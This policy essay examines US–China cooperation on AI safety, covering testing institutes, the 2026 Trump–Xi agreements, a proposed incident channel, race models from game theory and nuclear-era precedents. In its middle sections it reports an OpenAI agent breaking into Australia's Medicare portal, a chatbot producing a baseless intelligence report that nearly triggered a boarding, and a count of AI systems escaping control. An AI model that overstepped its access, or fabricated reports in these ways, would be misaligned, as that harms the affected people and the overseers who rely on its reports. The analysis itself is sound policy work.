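China has no exact equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as their counterpart, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025). It brings together universities, research institutes and government think tanks. In July 2025 an official of the state planning agency confirmed that the association's founders had acted with government support. It is still a loose coalition, so it could probably find Chinese testers for a joint project but not make commitments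 on behalf of the Chinese government.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has more technical strength. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new national working group on AI safety standards and wants countries to recognise each other's test results. But the laboratory also builds models, which is a drawback for an American partner. If CAISI showed it a better way to elicit dangerous skills, the people who learned the method would work alongside people who could train models to have those skills.

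Concordia AI has less authority but may be easier to work with. Its platform monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Testers in each country therefore already examine the other's models, but separately and with their own methods.

As a modest first joint test, CAISI and a Chinese partner could each run the same public questions on the same open-weight model and compare scores. Neither would have to hand over a model or a secret question. If one team scored 60% and the other 40%, they would have to find out why, which could be awkward if the higher score came from an elicitation method that the first team wanted to keep private. Even so, both governments would learn how far they could trust each other's results. Asia Society's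 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that if neither side has agencies able to evaluate models, official talks will produce "a channel rather than a process".

### How Chinese developers test for severe risks

Chinese companies publish much less about severe risks than leading American ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published policies on the most dangerous capabilities, none of them from mainland China. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish such policies. Compliance has been patchy worldwide, but none of the Chinese signatories had done so by late 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

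In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises at home, agreeing to test their models and set up safety teams. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the scheme and published an expanded version in July 2025. Concordia AI says five companies then joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers says DeepSeek was missing from the second round. DeepSeek may have stayed on the original list without endorsing the new text. The companies described their practices too generally to show how well any of them tests its models.

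CAICT also tests models itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that CAICT found most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT withholds the names of most models it tests, so neither customers nor foreign governments can tell which companies did badly. CAICT takes loss of control less seriously than the scientists at the IDAIS meetings do, ranking it a medium-to-low priority because it thinks it unlikely in the near term.

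Shanghai AI Laboratory is more open about its tests. Alongside its framework, the lab published results for 18 models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. A yellow line in each area gives early warning, and a red line marks a danger that should stop development or release. No model crossed a red line, though some reached the yellow zone. Those results date from July 2025, well before models such as Kimi K3. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk scores on its own platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

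Some Chinese companies have since become more careful. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had taken steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Concordia provides much of the English-language information about Chinese safety work, but it also helps to write the frameworks and promotes cooperation, so outside checks such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 are valuable.

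Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) observed in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that a shortage of computing power also limits what Chinese developers can test. A thorough test may need thousands of long attempts at a task, on chips that a company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers. American companies have more chips, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even their fuller policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. CAISI and its British counterpart can test an open-weight Chinese model without the developer's help, but only after its release.

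## What the two governments have discussed and agreed

Governments that want to reduce a shared danger can take four steps, each more demanding than the last. They can talk about it, state a shared principle, set up a working procedure that named offices must follow when a particular event happens, and accept verification, which lets each side check that the other keeps its word.

Nuclear power has examples of both a working procedure and verification. The procedure is in a convention that governments signed after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It requires a country to warn others at once if an accident may send radiation across its border, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. International inspectors provide verification when they measure the uranium at a nuclear plant.

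On AI, the United States and China have talked, stated principles and promised a procedure. They have agreed nothing on verification.

| Date | Event | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Since October 2019 | Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Talking, unofficially |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Talking |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting in Lima | A shared principle on nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Beijing | A promise to talk |
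| 20–23 September 2026 | Trade round in New York and Washington | Talking |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Washington | A regular dialogue and a promise to set up a procedure |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | A shared principle on military AI, by the American account |

### Before 2026

The oldest of these talks are unofficial. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars to discuss AI and national security. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed the Shanghai safety statement, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, described the early meetings in the magazine Noema in 2020. The group had discussed which targets AI weapons should never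 attack and how closely people should supervise the weapons. It could also spend years on problems that officials might cover in an afternoon, such as what each side means by its terms, and that work produced its joint glossary.

Official talks began later. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to them in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the lack of a second meeting on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The two governments' summaries fit this account, reporting that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and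 the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

The mismatch was probably not the only cause. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, the subject China cared about most. A US presidential election was also six months away, so Chinese officials had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might soon leave office.

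Even without a second round of talks, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, though MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement. Each side already wanted to keep human control for its own reasons, so the diplomats only had to negotiate the time and place of the statement.

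The nuclear principle also covers only the decision to fire, not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the principle would still be met because a human would make the decision. Even this limited promise would be extremely difficult to verify, because inspectors would have to examine the software that commands nuclear forces, which neither country is likely to show a rival.

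### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments described their next agreement differently from the start. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, and mentioned no protocol or particular danger.

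The first session did not take place for another four months, and the mood beforehand was poor. On 8 September, American agencies published their accusations about distillation. The same week, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Stanciuc reported that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent called this a way to move "from opaque to more transparency" and presented it as a line of communication, not a treaty. China did not say that day whether it accepted. The commerce ministry said in a statement carried by People's Daily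 Online that the wider trade round continued in New York and Washington until 23 September.

Placing AI inside the trade talks solved one problem with the Geneva talks, because the leading negotiators on both sides were now senior economic officials who could get a decision from their presidents. It did less to add technical expertise, since their staffs specialise in tariffs and market access. It also ties AI to other trade issues, so a dispute over tariffs could delay talks on AI that escapes human control.

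*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 that retells a CNN report, gives a more dramatic explanation of the September agreement. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the US and Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis, and the military called off the operation.

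CNN relied on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they were unaware of the incident. The essay links the incident to the incident channel because CNN published the story two days before the Manhattan talks, which is weak evidence. The presidents had agreed in May to hold talks, so the story can't be why officials met, though it may have made it easier to win support for an alert system.

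### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own text at the end of Xi's visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
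| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The countries agree on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term. The Chinese government kept using "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" when giving Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when giving Xi's.

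The Trump administration evidently uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than any human. The difference is mostly a matter of presentation, but it could cause trouble in a working procedure. Under the researchers' meaning, an attack by one of today's models would not be an "SI incident", and nobody would have to report it. A definition in the agreement would remove the ambiguity.

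The dates also differ, as an October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) likewise put the next round in November.

Neither text defines an incident, the most important detail for the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but so far the two governments have agreed only that the channel should exist.

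The two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's Chinese text of the summit outcomes. They already have telephone lines, but getting someone to answer has been difficult. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing refused.

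### How the incident channel would handle a real case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Although Australia is a close American ally, its government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the portal had belonged to a Chinese hospital, the warning would have had to go through more steps, from OpenAI to Washington, then to Beijing, and then to the hospital.

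The incident channel would cover only communication between the two governments. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The US government would therefore be responsible for reporting what an American model does. But the company usually knows first, and the government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. The channel would not have shortened the months that passed before anyone told the authorities.

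The channel therefore depends on each country's domestic reporting rules. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's emergency office, not to the federal government, and a break-in with minor effects might not count as a critical safety incident. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident on their own systems to the authorities.

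In the hospital case, Beijing might hear of the break-in from the hospital long before Washington heard of it from OpenAI. Chinese officials would see an unexplained intrusion from American servers and might take it for espionage. To be of use at that point, a channel between the two governments would have to carry questions as well as warnings, and someone in Washington would need the power to demand a quick answer from the company.

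It is not clear who that would be. Bessent has led the American side, but the Treasury doesn't examine rogue software. CAISI, the cybersecurity agencies and the companies have the technical knowledge. Nor is it clear who would answer in Beijing. If the call reached a trade official outside working hours, that person would need to know which network to disconnect, or at least whom to contact.

The threshold is just as hard to set. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so it might not count as a national security event under Bessent's proposal. In that case, no alert would have gone through the channel even if every office had worked perfectly. A very low threshold would produce too many alerts. 虎嗅网 cites a British count of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July, or about ten a day, and officials who received that many alerts would soon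 stop reading them carefully.

One solution is to have two levels of reporting. A serious incident that directly affects the other country would require a call within hours, even if the facts were still uncertain. Lesser incidents could go into a monthly summary. The Medicare breach, with a Chinese victim, would probably require a call, because an agent had entered a government system and nobody could know at first how much it had done.

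The governments also disagree over who defines a serious threat. According to 虎嗅网, China insists on reciprocity and does not want Washington alone to decide. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to report. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told the account that time had been too short in September, so the details would have to wait until November.

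A penalty for not reporting would make the channel much stronger, but enforcing it would require verification, because someone would have to discover that an incident had happened. The penalty would also affect the two countries unequally. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers and can search its records for misuse, but Moonshot can't do this for a copy of Kimi that criminals have downloaded and run in a third country. China could therefore follow the agreement in good faith and still have nothing to report about many incidents involving Chinese models.

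### What the Shenzhen principle covers

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave several versions of the new principle in one television interview, AsiaOne reported. The broadest was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The narrower ones were that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the principle would work.

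Whether automatic missile defence is allowed depends on the version of the rule. A warship's last line of defence is a gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun can hit it from 1,500 metres away, the ship has five seconds, which is too short for anyone to study the evidence and approve each shot. If humans must take part in "any" decision, using the gun breaks the rule unless switching it on counts as taking part. Under the narrower versions, the gun is almost certainly allowed, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation.

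Both countries had already allowed for such weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempted supervised systems for local defence from its special review by senior officials. In 2022 China told a UN arms-control forum that unacceptable weapons were those with a combination of features, including being impossible to stop once started. It seems unlikely that in Shenzhen the two presidents meant to give up their ships' defences.

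A target list is a more worrying case, because here the principle may apply and still achieve little. Suppose software proposes 200 targets at the start of a war and a commander has 20 minutes to approve them. That leaves six seconds for each. The commander has launched the operation, so a human was involved, but has done little more than read the names. This is not far-fetched. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target that an AI system had picked out. (The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account of how it used such systems.)

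In the cargo ship case, by CNN's account, humans took part at every stage: an analyst asked the chatbot, officers believed the report, and people prepared the boarding. The principle would therefore have permitted the whole operation. The senior analyst was able to stop it because they had the time, knowledge and authority to reject what the chatbot had written. A useful rule would have to require all three, and a record of the decision would let investigators check afterwards whether the person had them.

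Even the narrow version of the Shenzhen principle would rule out a system that launched a large counterattack by itself when its sensors detected an attack. As militaries act faster, they may be tempted to build such a system, because a side that waits for a human to decide could lose its weapons before using them. The principle also covers conventional war, which the Lima statement does not.

China's account of Shenzhen does not contain the principle. According to a report from Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure AI always stays under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same promise. The public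 evidence for the Shenzhen principle comes from the American side, from Bessent, a finance minister whose department has no authority over either country's weapons.

### Whether the November exchange took place

星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported in September that Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control. In a speech on 10 November, he said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

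The Chinese side gave AI less prominence. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer held a video call on 6 November, 13 days before the presidents met. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reported China's serious concern over recent American trade restrictions but did not mention AI.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. But neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor the coverage of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the dialogue, and in early December none had been confirmed. If officials met privately, they may have settled some details of the incident channel. Otherwise, the dialogue had missed its first deadline, at least in the Chinese version.

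China Daily reported that experts at a Brookings event in October named two modest goals for the November meeting: turning the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and finding a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan thought both were feasible. Neither government has shown publicly that either goal was met.

### Rival plans for the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay limited, with technical experts from government agencies meeting regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The experts would begin with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Each country would do what it thought sensible anyway, informed by what it had learned from the other, without trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel",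 a term they take from Matt Sheehan.

They would keep three disputes out of the exchange to protect it: chip controls, Chinese access to closed American models, and China's policy of publishing its models' weights. American pressure on China to stop publishing would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor and would contradict the Trump administration's support for open models. They would still let experts discuss how to secure open models.

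That compromise is sensible for a first meeting but leaves a large gap. Nobody can recall published weights, so the talks would eventually have to address the policy question of when a developer should hold a model back.

Parallel action is also limited by whether each country can rely on the other. Suppose a country that delays a risky model by two months loses 10 units of advantage, and the delay gives both countries 6 units of safety each. A country acting alone would lose 10 and gain 6, so it won't delay. If both countries delayed a model, each would lose at most 10 and gain 12, so both would be better off.

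Testing a model for weapons skills may well be worthwhile for the country that does it, as may fixing a flaw in its own network. Holding back a profitable model in the middle of a race probably isn't, and it would need a commitment that the other side could check.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants more ambitious agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, while the US keeps or tightens its chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the talks like arms control. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, shares their doubts because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such a negotiation. He would start with standards and guidelines. McGuire's plan is the only one here that tries to address the problem in the arithmetic above, but nobody has yet shown how to verify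 the limits.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis mechanism as a middle course, with red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and misuse by outsiders. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments promised a crisis channel without any red lines, so the two were slightly too pessimistic about the channel.

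Trump's view limits how far all these plans can go. During the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI should stay "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the US lose its lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bilateral talks suit this position because they don't commit the US to any international body.

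Xi says that AI must always remain under human control. China also wants more countries involved. Its government has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and 玉渊谭天 wants the US–China talks to include other countries' voices. When asked on 16 November about an American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, China News Service reported.

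Trump's and Xi's positions are closer than they sound. Beijing's position serves China's interests as much as Washington's serves American ones, because a global body would give China a say in rules that American companies would have to follow. "Human control" commits China to very little until someone defines the term. Before the September summit, both sides had dismissed calls to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump called the fears behind those calls a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of spreading fear to help the US.

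### What the Miami meeting could add

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The summit is unlikely to produce a broad statement on governing AI, because the United States is hosting and has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two presidents could still make progress bilaterally. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could easily include the incident channel.

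The most useful additions would be a named office in each country, a definition of an incident, a time limit and a date for the first test message. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent test messages every hour, so both sides knew it worked before they needed it. A joint sentence on military AI would also help by showing whether China accepts what Bessent announced.

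Trade may take up most of the time, because the presidents still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce. Bessent and He, who would have to work out the details of the incident channel, are also responsible for the trade negotiations.

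## Whether research ties make safety agreements more likely

Presidents and trade negotiators made the promises of 2026, and scientists had no visible part in them. Supporters of joint research still argue that it makes agreements on AI safety easier to reach. Their argument has four premises. First, contact between scientists shows each country what the other can do and what it fears. Second, this knowledge makes each country less tempted to cut safety in order to win. Third, scientists who come to share views can take them to their own governments. Fourth, both countries can get these benefits without giving each other dangerous capabilities.

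Colleagues learn about each other, but it is less clear whether that knowledge makes a race safer. Game theorists have built models to study the question. The best evidence on what scientists can tell their governments, and how much they have to reveal, comes from nuclear weapons.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance fixes somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

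score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the degree of enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If µ is 2, a skilled team can outscore even a rival that takes no precautions, but if µ is 0.1, who wins depends almost entirely on recklessness.

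Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both take full precautions. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by five percentage points, but it would also add ten points to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of *c* / (1 + *e*), which gives 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.5 for the weaker. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

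If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can't stay at 0.6, because the weaker team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. The weaker team would then succeed nearly 40% of the time, which is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, where the weaker team could catch up only by giving up all safety, which would make victory worthless. The chance of disaster is then 80%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

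A wide gap has the opposite effect. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, a leader who knew only its own strength would choose a safety level of 0.9, leaving a 10% risk. If it also knew how far behind its rival was, it could take full precautions.

The table averages over all possible pairs of teams, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | µ | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If both know both |
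|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Openness between rivals is not always safer. Learning the rival's capability raises the average danger when skill matters a lot, and lowers it when skill matters less and enmity is moderate.

In the model, by contrast, lower enmity never increases the risk. With µ at 2 and both capabilities known, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Joint research might therefore help more by reducing hostility than by spreading information. But enmity in the model means how badly one side would take the other's victory, and it isn't clear that friendships between researchers change that for their governments.

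Adding a third team to the first row also raises the risk with full information, from 42% to 53%. Three American companies are already racing one another, so some of the risk would remain even if the US and Chinese governments trusted each other completely.

### When luck decides the race

In that model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They use a formula that turns a lead in score into a chance of winning:

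chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

*m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

A state gains more from cutting safety when decisiveness (*m*) is higher. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% when *m* is 20, but only to about 52% when *m* is 1. When *m* is 1, the extra danger is hardly worth it, even for a state that knows its rival is close behind. States that discover they are far apart still feel less pressure to cut safety, so public knowledge of their positions does more good than harm.

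In one simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, states are safer if each knows only its own capability when *m* is above about 6. At lower values, they are safer if each also knows the other's. The two papers therefore agree where they overlap. Knowing a close rival's strength is most dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees winning, and much less dangerous when the outcome is largely luck.

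Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942, it was clearer how to build a bomb, and the race had become more dangerous.

Their other historical examples are less convincing because they show governments speeding up, which is not the same as taking fewer precautions. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four, while it had 40. Better information might well have slowed that race. In 1957, by contrast, the Soviets' public success with Sputnik, the first satellite,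 made the US hurry.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. More computing power improves models fairly predictably, which suggests a high *m*, but a lead of several months has not yet let any company or country shut out the rest. Companies in second or fifth place also release powerful models, so the danger doesn't come only from the winner. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause disasters too in their model of the race, states invested less in safety because each got less of the benefit from its own precautions.

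University research ties probably don't add much to what each country knows about the other's AI capabilities. Each can already test the other's public models, and joint papers reveal little about unreleased ones.

Contact could still teach each side how dangerous the technology is. Neither model covers this, because in both, teams already know how much risk comes with each safety level. If an American group showed a Chinese one that a common training method made AI systems deceive their users, both countries might take more care, even if the gap and the enmity between them stayed the same. This is a better reason for contact than learning about a rival's strength, though the two models can't be used to confirm it.

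*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and, in return, the leading country shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards of winning are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got help with civilian nuclear technology.

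### Helping a rival with nuclear safety

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working without a code. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would lock its own weapons. The United States lost nothing by sharing the idea, since a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

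When China asked for help with these locks, however, the United States refused. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request home from a visit to the Chinese test site in the early 1980s, and Energy Department officials argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade granting it. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

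In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions of this kind and argues that much depends on the technology's complexity. An official can explain the principle of a simple lock in a speech. A more complicated safety system requires engineers from both countries to work side by side, which takes trust and may expose how the weapons themselves work. In AI, a form for reporting incidents resembles the simple lock, while a joint method for drawing out a model's hacking skills is closer to the complicated system.

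The United States helped China guard nuclear and other radioactive material, which did not require sharing a warhead design. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories to study safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking uranium and plutonium. According to Hecker, these scientists laid the foundation of China's safeguards system and first applied what they had learned at China's two nuclear power plants. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories also helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material.

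Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped set up the exchanges with China's weapons laboratory, so his account is likely to be favourable. But it includes considerable evidence against the idea that rivals can keep safety work separate from other research. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese laboratory, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related tasks. The rest had other priorities, and the laboratory was much more interested in basic science. Hu added that working with Americans would improve China's science base at lower cost.

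A Chinese AI laboratory might answer the same way. If the United States offers only safety research, the Chinese participants may not find it worth their time, but offering more would start to strengthen a rival. The nuclear exchanges show that one country can help another with safety without sharing dangerous knowledge, but also that the less advanced side may want more than that.

The contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ended because of espionage, or at least because of the uproar about it. In 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and press coverage focused on Los Alamos. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, which had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide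 its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they could be useful for safety and non-proliferation.

Congress ignored that advice, Hecker writes, and the exchanges between the weapons laboratories stopped. Nobody has proved the accusation of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. When American officials tried to restart the exchanges a few years later, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Americans would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the two sides never resolved the disagreement. Rivalry between the two countries has since harmed official work on nuclear security again, although experts still hold unofficial talks, most recently near Beijing in July, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that helps to run them.

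### Scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best-known case of scientists changing a rival government's mind is missile defence. In the early 1960s many Soviet leaders thought a system for shooting down missiles was obviously good because it would protect their people. American scientists argued that it would make matters worse. If a defence could stop half of 1,000 warheads, a rival could restore the threat by building another 1,000. The rival could also use decoys, which cost much less than the interceptors needed to hit them.

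The scientists met through the Pugwash Conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons that began in 1957, and in a smaller US–Soviet study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts that in 1964 the Americans put the argument to high-level Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected limits on missile defence when President Lyndon Johnson proposed them. In 1972, however, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them only two small defended sites.

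*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) gives the two groups of scientists much of the credit and concludes that the Americans radically changed the Soviet position. Some of those involved agreed. A 1972 draft report from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, lists the ABM Treaty among several agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, has published part of the draft. But the report was written to tell the Soviet Academy of Sciences what Pugwash had achieved, and such reports tend to emphasize their subject's successes.

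*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a more sceptical study by Rani, considers what would have happened without the meetings. Rani concludes that the scientists probably made a significant difference, but the treaty might have come about anyway. Soviet leaders already had other reasons to favour limits, and the scientists gave them one more at the right moment. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed to limits without accepting the scientists' argument. Pugwash probably had little or no influence on the limits on offensive missiles agreed in the same year, which may have mattered more for the arms race.

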